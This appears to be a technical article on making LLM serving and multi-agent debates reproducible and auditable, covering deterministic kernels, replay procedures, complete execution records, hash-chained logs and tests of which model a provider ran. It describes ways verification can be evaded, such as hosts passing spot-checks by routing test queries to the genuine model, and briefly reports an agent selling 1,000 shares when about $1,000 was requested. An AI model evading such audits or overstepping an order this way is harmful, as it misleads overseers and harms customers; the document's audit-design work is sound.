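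Qi and colleagues make the output of chosen requests in a batch reproducible and let the others vary. Their system, BlockLock, sorts prompts into length classes. Its main version pads each prompt in a batch to the width of its class and keeps the number of requests fixed, so the kernels always receive inputs of the same shape. Under ordinary padding, two runs with different neighbouring requests gave the same text in 53% of comparisons. With BlockLock, the text matched in every comparison, on every model and GPU tested. The guarantee holds only if the batch size stays the same, so an operator who runs a request in a batch of four must rerun it in a batch of four.

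Qi and colleagues report that their own imitation of CoRun took about three times as long as BlockLock. The comparison filled only four of CoRun's 256 request slots, which is close to CoRun's worst case.

**Proving it.** Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, object that nobody had defined what a deterministic server should guarantee. Batch size is only one of the things that vary. A server may also process a long prompt in pieces of different sizes, or reuse stored results from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. Their definition covers all of this. Take a fixed configuration and two requests with the same prompt $x$ and the same initial state $s$ of the sampler, the part that makes the random draws. Let $\ell_k$ be the full list of scores at output position $k$, and $y_k$ the token chosen there. The server is deterministic if

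$$x = x' \ \text{and}\ s = s' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (\ell_k, y_k) = (\ell'_k, y'_k)$$

at every position that both runs reach, with the scores equal down to the last bit.

Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's did too with one choice of attention software, but with another, scores from generating a text matched scores from reading the same text as a prompt in only 3 of 384 comparisons. On Google's Gemma-3-4B, every deterministic configuration of both programs showed mismatches in all four kinds of test. vLLM's scores matched across different batches in 193 to 242 of 296 comparisons, depending on the attention software. The tests compare scores bit by bit, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily change the text, and Qin and colleagues say it isn't necessarily a bug. But an operator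 can't assume that a deterministic mode works for every model.

Vosti, their own engine, chooses its kernels when it starts and never changes them in response to load. A computer-checked proof shows that scheduling and the reuse of stored results cannot alter the scores, provided the kernels behave as specified, and a separate program checks the kernels. The engine proof is about 65,000 lines long and covers 14,000 lines of code. Vosti also passed all 5,488 practical comparisons, on seven models. The guarantee still assumes that the compiler, the GPU and the link between the two halves of the proof are correct. Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4, which send each token through only some of their parts.

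The overheads in the following table were measured on different models and machines and against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The figures for the vLLM and SGLang modes come from researchers proposing an alternative.

| Method | What it keeps fixed | Reported cost | Main condition or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines: new kernels | order of addition at every batch size | 42 seconds instead of 26 | needs specially written kernels |
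| SGLang and vLLM modes | the same | throughput down 24–36% for SGLang (offline tests) and up to 74% for vLLM | slows all requests; mismatches on some models |
| *DeepSeek-V4*: own kernels | the same | "negligible" for attention, without figures | needs specially written kernels |
| Gond and colleagues: LLM-42 | size of the checking pass | about 2% less throughput with one marked request in eleven | cannot reuse stored prompts |
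| Zhao and colleagues: CoRun | prompts alone, then a constant batch size | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's mode, usually less than ordinary serving | needs many simultaneous requests |
| Qi and colleagues: BlockLock | batch size and padded width | 5–7% more time than ordinary vLLM in batches of four | batch size must match between runs |
| Qin and colleagues: Vosti | kernels, whatever the load | generates faster than vLLM's mode; slower overall than SGLang's | one GPU; no mixture-of-experts models |

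### How far the guarantee reaches

All these methods guarantee identical output only if the model weights, serving software, number format, type of GPU and division of the model among GPUs stay the same. Changing the type of GPU or updating the software may bring in kernels that divide the sums differently. Splitting a model over four GPUs instead of two also changes how the partial sums combine, but Zhao and colleagues cite kernels by Ziyang Zhang and others that give the same result for different numbers of GPUs.

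If the regulator's inspector wants to rerun agent B's call exactly in two years, the bank must have kept the prompt, the seed, the model weights, and the exact software versions and settings. It also needs access to the same type of hardware. This is possible but expensive for a model the bank runs itself.

The bank also has to use the deterministic method for the original call. Suppose it ran the alert on an ordinary server, and the inspector later reruns it with batch-invariant kernels. The reruns will all agree with each other, perhaps a thousand times in a row, but they may still differ from the original, whose rounding depended on batches that nobody recorded. A mismatch would then not show that the bank had altered the transcript. (Some checks tolerate small numerical differences, and they are more useful in this situation.)

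### What a customer of a closed API can fix

Many companies send prompts to a provider's API instead of running models themselves. These customers can keep the prompt, the temperature and any other settings the provider exposes constant. Some APIs also accept a seed, and OpenAI published a guide to its seed setting in 2023. But customers can't choose the batch size, the kernels or the type of GPU, so they can't make the scores repeat unless the provider offers a deterministic mode and says what it covers.

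If the provider offers dated versions of a model, requesting one is safer than using a general name that may point to a newer model next month. This protects against an announced change of model, but not against changes to the hardware or serving software behind the same name. Once the provider retires the version, the bank can still show what it received, but neither it nor the inspector can run the call again unless the provider restores the model. A bank that has to answer complaints years later would need a contract that keeps the old version available, or a model whose weights it can store itself.

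Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models by Berk Atıl and others, in which every tested model's output varied under settings meant to be deterministic. In the most extreme case, the gap between the best and worst possible task results across repeated runs was 70%. An outsider cannot tell from such results whether batching, different hardware or a changed model caused the variation.

### Repeatable, stable and correct

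Low variance is enough to support claims about how a system usually treats a kind of alert. Bitwise determinism is a stricter requirement. The 80 answers about Feynman were worded differently, but both versions were true where they first diverged, since Queens is part of New York City. Likewise, the wording of the bank's debate might change on every run while the alert is still escalated 999 times out of 1,000.

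Determinism can hide how uncertain a decision was. If "dismiss" and "investigate" have nearly equal scores, a deterministic system at temperature zero picks the same one every time. An inspector who sees 1,000 identical verdicts might think the case was clear, when a tiny change in a score would have reversed the verdict. Saved scores would reveal a near-tie between two tokens, and runs with different seeds at a higher temperature would show how often the system reaches the other verdict.

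Repeating an answer also doesn't make it right. Qin and colleagues give the extreme case of an engine that returns zero for every score and always writes the same token. This engine satisfies their definition of determinism without running the model.

The guarantee also applies only to identical inputs. If an employee writes "transfer" instead of "payment" in the alert file, the model receives different tokens, and its scores can change by far more than a rounding error. The definition doesn't limit how much the answer can change. The permit office that hashed applicants' names was deterministic, yet changing one letter of a name could make someone lose a permit. The bank's model could similarly freeze an account because of an irrelevant word, and the bank could still reproduce that result every time for the inspector.

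Determinism makes a model's sensitivity to wording easier to test. On an ordinary server, if the answer changes after someone replaces "payment" with "transfer", the cause may be the new word or the load on the server. With a deterministic server and temperature zero, the new word must be the cause. A single changed answer could still come from a near-tie between two answers, so the inspector would need to try many rewordings that keep the meaning, over many alerts, before concluding that the model is sensitive to wording in general.

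## Re-running a whole debate and comparing the records

A debate repeats exactly only if all its model calls do. Suppose each of the seven calls in the bank's debate gives the same text with probability 0.95 whenever it receives the same input. The probability that the whole debate repeats is then

$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70$$

so about three reruns in ten would differ somewhere. For the debate to repeat 95% of the time, each call would have to repeat about 99.3% of the time. Five agents who talk for 20 rounds make a hundred calls, and at 0.95 per call fewer than one rerun in a hundred would match throughout.

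The 0.95 applies only while the inputs match. If agent B writes something different in call 2, calls 4 to 7 all receive different prompts. The calculation also assumes that the calls vary independently, which could be wrong if heavy server load affects all seven. Runs may also diverge earlier than they would if errors accumulated slowly. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents that handled the same patient repeatedly, the median point of divergence was the first step in three of four test conditions.

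A different transcript can still lead to the same verdict. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) had five copies of a small model discuss three designs for health insurance over 20 rounds. The model always chose its most likely token, and exact reruns produced the same text. The researchers then slightly changed the model's internal state at single tokens. When the top two tokens had close scores, this changed the text that followed in 604 of 5,120 trials. When one token was well ahead, the text changed in none of 2,560 trials.

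They carried 15 of these altered texts through to the end of the discussion. All 15 transcripts stayed different from the original, but only three ended in a different decision. (Three in fifteen is not an estimate for real debates, because the researchers picked cases in which the text had already changed, and the nudges were not meant to imitate hardware noise.)

### Order, timing, tools and retries

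Batch-invariant kernels and the other remedies for a single model call don't control what the debate software does between calls, such as choosing who speaks first. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested speaking order in debates between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds and then voted. The experiment covered ten pairings of models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, all at temperature zero. Among questions on which the stronger and weaker models had disagreed beforehand and the debate adopted one of their two answers, the stronger model's answer won 80% of the time when that model spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last.

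Speaking order may matter less in other debates. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. When the Republican or Democratic agent opened the debate, all the agents' attitudes leaned towards that agent's, but the difference between orders had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

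In the bank's debate, agents A, B and C write their opening arguments in parallel, and the software then lists all three in the prompts for calls 4 to 6. If it lists them in the order they arrive, a short delay on one server can change the prompts. Xu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others in which the viewpoints listed later had more influence on the outcome. The bank can keep the order the same in every run by always sorting the arguments by agent.

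Changing the agents' names can change the debate. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) gave agents new names and identifiers at the start of each run. Its conversations differed between runs at temperature zero, partly because those names were in the prompt.

Agents that use tools add another source of change. Suppose agent B can look up the recipient in a database of accounts reported for fraud, and someone reports the recipient's account overnight. If the debate is rerun the next day, agent B would get different evidence, and a new verdict might be reasonable.

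The number of calls can change too. Some programs call a model again when its answer has the wrong format or the connection fails. Others end a debate as soon as the agents agree, so one run may stop after two messages and the next continue to the limit. A program called a parser also has to find the word "escalate" in the judge's reply, and it needs a rule for replies where it finds nothing.

### Four procedures called replay

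Engineers use "replay" to mean different things. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for keeping evidence of agent runs, distinguishes between running a model again and reconstructing a run from a sealed record. For a debate, it helps to separate four procedures.

When software replays a debate from the stored record, it takes every model answer and tool result from the file and runs only the code in between (the parser, the vote count and the stopping rule). *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that does this for testing agents. The tool reproduced six recorded incidents identically 20 times without calling a model. This is limited evidence, because the answers came from the file and even the original runs used fixed stand-ins for the models. For the bank, a replay can confirm that the saved answers lead to "escalate" under the bank's own rules, but it can't show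 that any model wrote them.

The software also has to match each saved answer with the right call. Chronicle numbers the calls of each type and raises an error if a replay makes more or fewer of them than the original. It doesn't detect a change in their order if the counts stay the same, and it doesn't record parallel tool calls. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up each answer by a hash of the complete request. In a debate, this lookup could return the wrong copy's answer, because three copies of one model may receive identical prompts and answer differently. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires a replay to check both the request's content and its place in the sequence, and to have a record of every scheduling decision.

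In a **controlled replay**, the models run again, but the tools return their original results. This tests whether the agents would reach the same verdict from the same evidence. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that a list of saved tool results is not enough. If an agent sends the database a new query, the list has no result for it, so the operator needs a rule for that case.

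An inspector can freeze the debaters' arguments as well as the tools. Rerunning only call 7 with the six original arguments would show how much of the variation comes from the judge. Changing one of the arguments would make this a counterfactual replay, which tests how the arguments affect the verdict. Chawla and Koul use partial freezing to test repairs. In one of their incidents, a request for about $1,000 worth of shares led an agent to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chronicle ran the trading tool's new code on the model's recorded order to check that it would block the sale.

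A live rerun repeats everything with today's data to show what the bank would decide now. If the verdict changes, you can't tell from the rerun alone whether the data or the models caused the change.

The examiner runs the debate many times and counts the verdicts to estimate how often the procedure freezes the account in this case.

| Procedure | What runs again | Question it answers | Main limit |
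|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the stored record | parser, vote, stopping rule | Do these answers produce this verdict under the stated rules? | no evidence that the answers are genuine |
| Controlled replay | models, with frozen tool results | Would the same evidence lead to the same verdict? | needs a rule for new tool requests |
| Live rerun | models and tools | What would the system decide today? | mixes changed data with changed behaviour |
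| Verdict distribution | many replays or reruns | How often does the procedure reach each verdict? | says little about one particular run |

### One exact repeat or many runs

Language-model judges vary even with fixed settings, and how much they vary depends heavily on the task. The first experiment in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, at temperature zero. All ten verdicts agreed on 40 of the prompts, but on the other ten prompts about a third of the pairs of runs disagreed. The same model won overall every time, so a single run would have been enough to rank the two models but unreliable for judging any one of the ten close prompts.

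In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. A majority of about three trials was needed to reach 90% agreement, and 11 to reach 95%. For the hardest questions, even 50 trials were not enough for 95%. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found higher agreement when Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents had admitted to leaving work incomplete. A single verdict matched the majority of eight verdicts in 97.7% of cases. Because agreement differs this much between the two studies, the bank has to measure its own judge on its own alerts.

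A few replays give only a rough estimate. If 45 of 50 replays escalate the alert, the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. If all 50 do, the debate might still reach another verdict about 6% of the time.

An exact repeat is the better evidence for a claim about one record, such as that these prompts and settings produced this transcript. But this works only if the original run was deterministic too. For nondeterministic runs, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that reports how often a replayed agent takes the same action but doesn't guarantee a match.

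A distribution is also more informative for a customer who thinks the decision was arbitrary. Suppose the debate escalates her alert in 52% of runs with different seeds. She then has a good reason to ask for a human decision, even if the bank can reproduce its original verdict exactly. The distribution doesn't prove that anything went wrong in her case, but if the bank freezes accounts based on verdicts that depend this much on the seed, there is a problem with its procedure.

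Such a percentage also depends on what the examiner varied. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) ran five-agent committees on 12 policy scenarios, using a single GPU and deterministic settings. Every exact rerun gave an identical record, so 100% of a scenario's reruns reached the same decision. They then prepared 20 versions of each scenario (the original, ten rephrasings and nine changes of formatting) and checked by hand that the facts and options stayed the same. The committees often reached different decisions on different versions. When the agents judged once without discussion, the decisions often varied less, though not in every scenario. Discussion seems to have amplified differences that the wording had already caused.

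The same researchers ran committees of commercially hosted models at temperature zero, this time without changing the wording. They measured the average distance $D(t)$ between different runs' preferences after $t$ rounds, and fitted a curve of the form

$$D(t) \approx D_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $D_0$ is the starting distance and a positive $\lambda$ means that the runs drift apart. In one health-policy scenario, $\lambda$ was 0.022 for five copies of one model without assigned roles, or about 2% more distance per round. With five different models it was 0.095, or about 10% per round. Assigning roles to the different models brought it down to 0.052, although roles had increased it for the copies. Limiting each agent's view to the last three arguments, where it had previously seen 15, slowed the drift in all four scenarios tested. The bank's agents exchange arguments only once, so they have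 less time to drift, and nobody has shown that these figures carry over to fraud alerts.

An examiner who reports that a debate escalates in 90% of runs should say whether the runs differed in seed, argument order, the wording of the file, or only server load.

### What counts as the same run

Two runs can reach the same verdict but have little else in common. Khatchadourian, who works at IBM, studied this in two papers on financial agents. Both papers test single tool-using agents on synthetic cases, so they provide evidence about comparing records rather than about debates.

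*Replayable Financial Agents* distinguishes several levels of comparison:

1. The final decision.
2. The set of tools the agent used.
3. The sequence of tools, with order and repetitions.
4. The sequence with the arguments of each call, which here means the inputs to the tool.
5. The sequence with arguments and returned results.

Two runs that match at level 5 also match at levels 2 to 4. They can still differ on the decision, because an agent can consult the same tools and reach a different conclusion.

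The study counts a case as unanimous only if all its runs match. This makes the score depend on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the probability that $k$ independent runs all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

This is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. An operator could therefore raise its score by running fewer repetitions.

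Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs from two tasks: sorting alerts about transactions, with the same three options as the bank's debate, and handling errors in financial data. On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 ran three times on each of 50 cases. The three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, which involved a negative trade price, the model decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human only in the first.

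Conversely, GPT-OSS 20B followed the same sequence of tools in every run of three alert cases, but its decision changed. Granite 3.3 scored 100% on tool sequences because it never called a tool.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compares fuller records. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran three times on 100 cases, again split between alerts and data errors. The study uses a more lenient measure, the share of runs that match the most common result, so two matching runs out of three count as 67%.

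| What the runs had to match on | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The percentages cover 570 of the 600 runs because Khatchadourian excluded every case in which one of the three records was invalid. That left Claude Sonnet 5 with 44 data cases, one fewer than the planned minimum.

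Some of the differences are trivial. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs, and always escalated. It worded its reasons for alerting a human differently each time, which is enough to break an exact match. But it also used different terms across the runs to search the history of earlier repairs. One search found nothing, while the other two returned an entry summarising 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. Comparing only the tool names would not have shown that the agent made one of its three decisions without this evidence.

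Low agreement on tool paths can be avoided. When two local models followed a fixed procedure that required the same four tool calls in every case, the calls matched completely across all their valid runs, including arguments and results. The bank could similarly require every agent to make the same lookups before arguing, but then an agent couldn't follow up on anything unusual.

In a debate, the equivalent of a tool path is the series of answers and arguments that led to the verdict. Two runs of the bank's debate might both end with a verdict to escalate, but in one B switches to that answer after reading the other agents' responses, and in the other B gives it from the start. Only the first run would support a claim that discussion changed B's answer.

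### Agreement between incomplete records

Comparing runs can reveal differences only in what the software recorded. In a *DFAH-Bench* test of this, two small local models each ran eight simple accounting cases three times, for a total of 48 runs. Every decision and every tool path matched across the three repeats. Khatchadourian then made one version of the records without the first tool call and another without any tool calls. Agreement stayed perfect because the same thing was missing from each record.

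A check of the file format also accepted all the damaged records, since an empty list of calls is valid. Checking that the required tools appeared caught half of them, but missed the other half because those cases didn't require any tools. Comparing each record with a second log caught every deletion. The part of the program that runs the tools had written this log as each call finished. Because the record and the log came from the same program, an error that affected both would still have escaped. A bank that wanted better evidence could use logs from the database that answered the queries.

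One of the models also returned "investigate" in all three runs of a case that an explicit rule of the exercise required it to escalate, and it received a perfect score for agreement.

### Verdicts that no model gave

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, when the parser couldn't find an answer, the program filled in the last option on its list, which was "investigate" for alerts and "quarantine" for data errors. The surviving logs don't distinguish these defaults from real answers, so an agent that wrote something unreadable in all three runs would appear perfectly consistent. *DFAH-Bench* includes older records with the same defect and calculates how much it might affect the results. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, decisions agreed 5 percentage points more often than tool sequences did. The number of defaults among its 300 runs is unknown, but in the worst case, 16 would reduce that gap to zero.

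The problem is worse in a debate, because a default verdict can look like a change of mind. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), two models judged which of two answers, A or B, was better, and then argued for up to three rounds. If the parser couldn't read a verdict in the first round, the program recorded A. If it couldn't read one in a later round, the program kept the verdict from the round before. The program saved each round's verdict, but not the models' responses or whether the parser had succeeded.

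The results looked like strong evidence for debate. When Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. Pairs from the same family, and pairs of strong models, gained between 0.5 and 5 points. The small model may have learned from its opponent's arguments. But suppose that a model is right in 90% of its readable verdicts, that the parser can't read 40% of its verdicts in the first round, and that A is the better answer half the time. Its recorded accuracy in the first round would be

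$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$$

If all its later verdicts were readable, the figure would rise to 0.90 without any model persuading another. (These numbers are invented.) The default for later rounds, by contrast, makes a model whose replies have become unreadable appear to stand by its view. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how often either default applied without running the experiment again. They treat the result as suggestive and use it to argue that debates need an audit trail.

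Limits on the length of the input can have the same effect. In another experiment in *DFAH-Bench*, a simulated banking assistant needed approval from a second model before it could change anything. If the file for the second model exceeded 90,000 bytes, the software refused the action without sending the file to that model. The third refusal ended the assistant's attempts. In 124 of the 179 runs that ended this way, every refusal came from the size limit. A debate's transcript gets longer with every round, so a long debate could exceed such a limit just before the judge is due to read it.

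The bank should therefore treat an unreadable reply or an oversized file as no verdict, and pass the alert to an employee. Khatchadourian rejects unreadable answers this way in newer experiments. Rejecting them leaves gaps in the data, which can distort the results if difficult cases fail more often.

### The fields of a complete execution record

In *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a run as evidence only if its record is complete. They exclude runs that lack, for instance, a final outcome or a description of the system that chose the actions, and they record the reason for each exclusion. Their format includes hashes of the prompt, the raw output and the parsed action. A hash can show that a text has changed, but, as Khatchadourian notes, explaining the change requires the text itself. A debate's record therefore needs the full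 texts as well as the hashes.

The following fields would have prevented or exposed the failures described above.

| Field | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Every attempt under its own identifier, including failed ones | a successful retry hides the attempt before it |
| The complete prompt for each call, with agents' names and the order of earlier messages | new names changed conversations at temperature zero; speaking order changed whose answer won, as Xu and colleagues found |
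| The settings actually sent and the model version returned | logs in both of Khatchadourian's studies showed temperature zero for Claude models, but the requests had left it out |
| Random choices, clock readings and the order in which parallel calls finished | software in *The Log is the Agent* that read the current time passed a loose replay and failed a strict one |
| Tool calls with arguments and returned values | the same tools in the same order fetched different evidence in *DFAH-Bench* |
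| A separate log from whatever ran the tools | agreement stayed perfect after someone deleted the calls |
| The raw text of every answer, the parser's version, whether it succeeded, and any default it used | Yang and colleagues could not separate persuasion from parsing |
| Every agent's answer in every round | 12 of the 15 altered discussions that Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed ended in the original decision, so the verdict alone would have hidden the change |
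| Why the run stopped, including any limit it reached | 124 runs ended without a refusal from the approving model |
| Original entries, with corrections added separately | a program in *Replayable Financial Agents* rewrote the logs of cases with changing decisions and left their tool results empty |

Keeping all this takes little time or storage. Chronicle added 23 millionths of a second and at most 1.44 kilobytes per recorded step, and a debate with prompts a hundred times as long would still fit in a few megabytes. Privacy is a harder problem, because the record contains the customer's payments, phone number and account details. Chronicle removes sensitive values before it stores anything. But if the bank deleted the phone numbers from its saved prompts, an inspector who ran the debate again would give the models a different alert file. The bank would have to keep the original under restricted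 access, or replace each value consistently before the models first read the file.

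## Proving which model ran and that the record is unaltered

The bank gives the inspector a record with every field filled in: seven prompts, seven answers, the seeds, the settings and the times. Someone at the bank may still have changed agent B's first answer last week. Or the record may be exactly what the bank received, but the company hosting the models ran a smaller, cheaper model than the bank paid for. The inspector needs different evidence for each case, since the bank could be either the culprit or the victim.

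### Chaining the entries of a log

Storing a hash beside each log entry achieves little, because whoever edits the entry can replace the hash too. A hash chain makes every hash depend on all the entries before it. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010), in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, give entry $i$ a sequence number $s_i$, a type $t_i$ (such as "sent" or "received"), a content $c_i$, and the hash

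$$h_i = H\big(h_{i-1} \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, t_i \,\|\, H(c_i)\big), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. With one entry for each call in the bank's debate, this works as follows.

1. The software logs B's first answer as entry 2 and computes $h_2$ from that answer and $h_1$.
2. It uses $h_2$ to compute $h_3$, then $h_3$ to compute $h_4$, and so on up to the judge's verdict in entry 7.
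3. The bank signs $h_7$ and sends it to the regulator at once.
4. If someone edits entry 2 a week later, every hash from $h_2$ onwards changes, and $h_7$ no longer matches the regulator's copy.

The third step is essential because, if nobody outside the bank held $h_7$, the bank could edit entry 2 and recompute every hash that depends on it in a fraction of a second. Once the regulator holds $h_7$, the bank is committed to the whole log, and the regulator has to store only one short number. The signature also exposes a bank that shows different versions of its log to two examiners, since the bank would have signed two different hashes for the same sequence number.

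But the chain protects entries only after the bank commits to them. If the bank's software writes an invented answer into entry 2 before computing the hash, the chain will still be valid. Signatures from other parties help here. In Haeberlen and colleagues' design, the sender signs each message and the receiving machine logs the signature, so that machine can't invent incoming messages. If the model provider signed each answer together with its prompt, the bank couldn't invent or alter an answer either.

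A provider's signature does not protect the client from cheating by the provider. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving what a model API ran, points out that a signed receipt comes from the same party whose cheating the client wants to detect.

### Logging the inputs and running the software again

Haeberlen and colleagues combined the chain with replay to check whether the logged software is what really ran. In their scenario, Alice relies on software on Bob's computer, which she can't inspect. Bob runs the software in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. The virtual machine's monitor logs every message and every event that the software doesn't determine, such as the exact moment of a timer signal. Alice checks the log against the signed hashes she has collected. She then starts her own trusted copy of the software from the same initial state, feeds it the logged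 inputs and events, and compares its messages with the ones Bob's machine sent.

If Bob's modified software sent messages that the correct version could never have sent, the replay fails no matter what he put in the log. Alice therefore doesn't have to trust the monitor that wrote the log. The researchers tested this on the online game Counterstrike with 26 cheats from the internet, and the method could detect all of them without prior information about how they worked. The frame rate fell from 158 to 137 frames per second, and each player's log grew by about 148 megabytes an hour.

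Alice can save time by replaying only some segments of the log, each from a saved snapshot. But a fault in a segment she skips may permanently change the machine's state, and later segments would then replay without error.

All this applies almost unchanged to the program that runs a debate. The models' answers are incoming messages, and the inspector can replay the ordering of arguments, the parser and the vote exactly. Checking the models in the same way requires a copy of their weights and a deterministic server for both the original run and the replay. Without that determinism, even an honest provider would often fail the check.

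A bank could also keep trying new random seeds until it liked the verdict. That run would pass the replay, because the seed is one of the logged inputs and the replay shows only that some correct run fits the messages. The bank could do this unless the seed had to come from a source it doesn't control, as in the redesigned visa lottery.

### Measuring how far a token misses

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, drop the requirement of an exact match and measure the size of each mismatch. Their main method, Token-DiFR, makes use of the way most serving programs, including vLLM, draw tokens at random. The program adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. If the random numbers follow a particular distribution, called Gumbel, each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should. For a token with score $\ell_i$ and noise $g_i$ at temperature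 $T$, the total is

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

The seed determines all the noise, so anyone with the seed and the sampling code can reproduce it. The verifier then follows five steps.

1. It gives a trusted copy of the model the prompt together with the complete answer that the provider claims.
2. The copy computes the scores at every position in one pass. This often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating text does.
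3. At each position the verifier adds the seeded noise and finds the token $\hat{t}$ that should have won.
4. It measures how far the claimed token $t^*$ falls short, $\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$.
5. It caps very large values, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with the averages from runs known to be honest.

Suppose a model is choosing one token at temperature 1. "Dismiss" has a score of 2.0 and "investigate" 1.5, and the seed produces noise of 0.3 and 0.9 for them. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the model should choose "investigate". The deviation is zero if the record contains "investigate" and 0.1, the difference between the totals, if it contains "dismiss".

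One flipped token matters much less here than in an exact rerun, because the verifier reads the recorded answer instead of generating its own. After a mismatch, it continues from the recorded token. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest providers and the verifier.

A deviation of 0.1 is weak evidence that the provider changed the model. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, roughly one token in a thousand fell short by more than 0.12. When the provider had secretly quantized the model to 4 bits (stored its weights less precisely to save memory), one or two tokens in a hundred fell short by more than 1. Most tokens still matched, so the verifier needs a few hundred to distinguish the quantized model from the original.

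The accuracy measure is AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered model scores worse than an honest batch. Guessing would give 0.5. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, the AUC for 4-bit quantization was 0.978 with 100 tokens and 0.9993 with 300. If the verifier may wrongly accuse only 1% of honest batches, the corresponding measure is 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect, between 1,000 and 5,000 when only the model's intermediate results were stored at lower precision. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was still hard to detect on Qwen3-30B-A3B after 10,000 tokens when the honest runs came from different types of GPU, but a few thousand were enough when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

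These tests are meant to catch a provider who cheats on everything, but an inspector may be more worried about a single word, the judge's "escalate". Averaging over the whole answer would hide one altered word. The inspector could check that position separately, and a deviation of 3 there would be hard to explain as rounding. But when two options nearly tie, which is when the verdict was most open, someone could swap them with a deviation of only 0.1, and it would look like ordinary noise.

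Some related methods compare the model's internal values instead of its words. The provider sends a compressed fingerprint of these values with each answer, and a verifier with the weights recomputes it. Karvonen and colleagues' version recognised 4-bit quantization from two tokens. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports detecting 96% of manipulations, against 83% for an earlier fingerprint called TOPLOC. But a fingerprint shows only that the model produces those values when it reads the text. Someone could write agent B's argument by hand, run it through the genuine model and get a matching fingerprint. The seed check is much better evidence when someone may have edited the transcript.

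Token-DiFR requires the weights, the seed, the provider's sampling code and a reference copy that the verifier trusts. The seed isn't needed at temperature zero, so customers can already spot-check companies that host open models. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Two had scores consistent with the precision they advertised, and the other three diverged more. At least two of those three were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest host could also pass this check by running the full model only for temperature-zero requests.

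### Testing a closed API from outside

With a closed model, the customer has no weights to compare against and often sees only text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested what such a customer could still find out. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copy were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Asking models about their own size or precision worked in fewer than 5% of attempts. A statistical comparison of many outputs could detect some quantized models, but it failed when the provider used the substitute for only a fifth of requests. Comparing answers at temperature zero also failed, because over 100 queries, outputs from the hosted versions of two open models never exactly matched those from the researchers' local copies.

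Log probabilities, which record how likely each token was under the model, are stronger evidence of which model ran. But checking them requires a reference copy of the model, and a provider can stop disclosing them. The provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a cheaper test. Bruckner asked 165 models, in four languages, for a random number, colour, animal and similar things, and found that each model's choices were skewed in its own way. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always returned 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The auditor collects such answers from a trusted deployment of the model and from the endpoint under test, then measures how far apart the two distributions are. With all 40 combinations of task and language, the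 equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at the chosen threshold the test rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, it was 10.6%. The test could not distinguish one endpoint, which a company marketed as its own proprietary model, from an openly available Qwen model.

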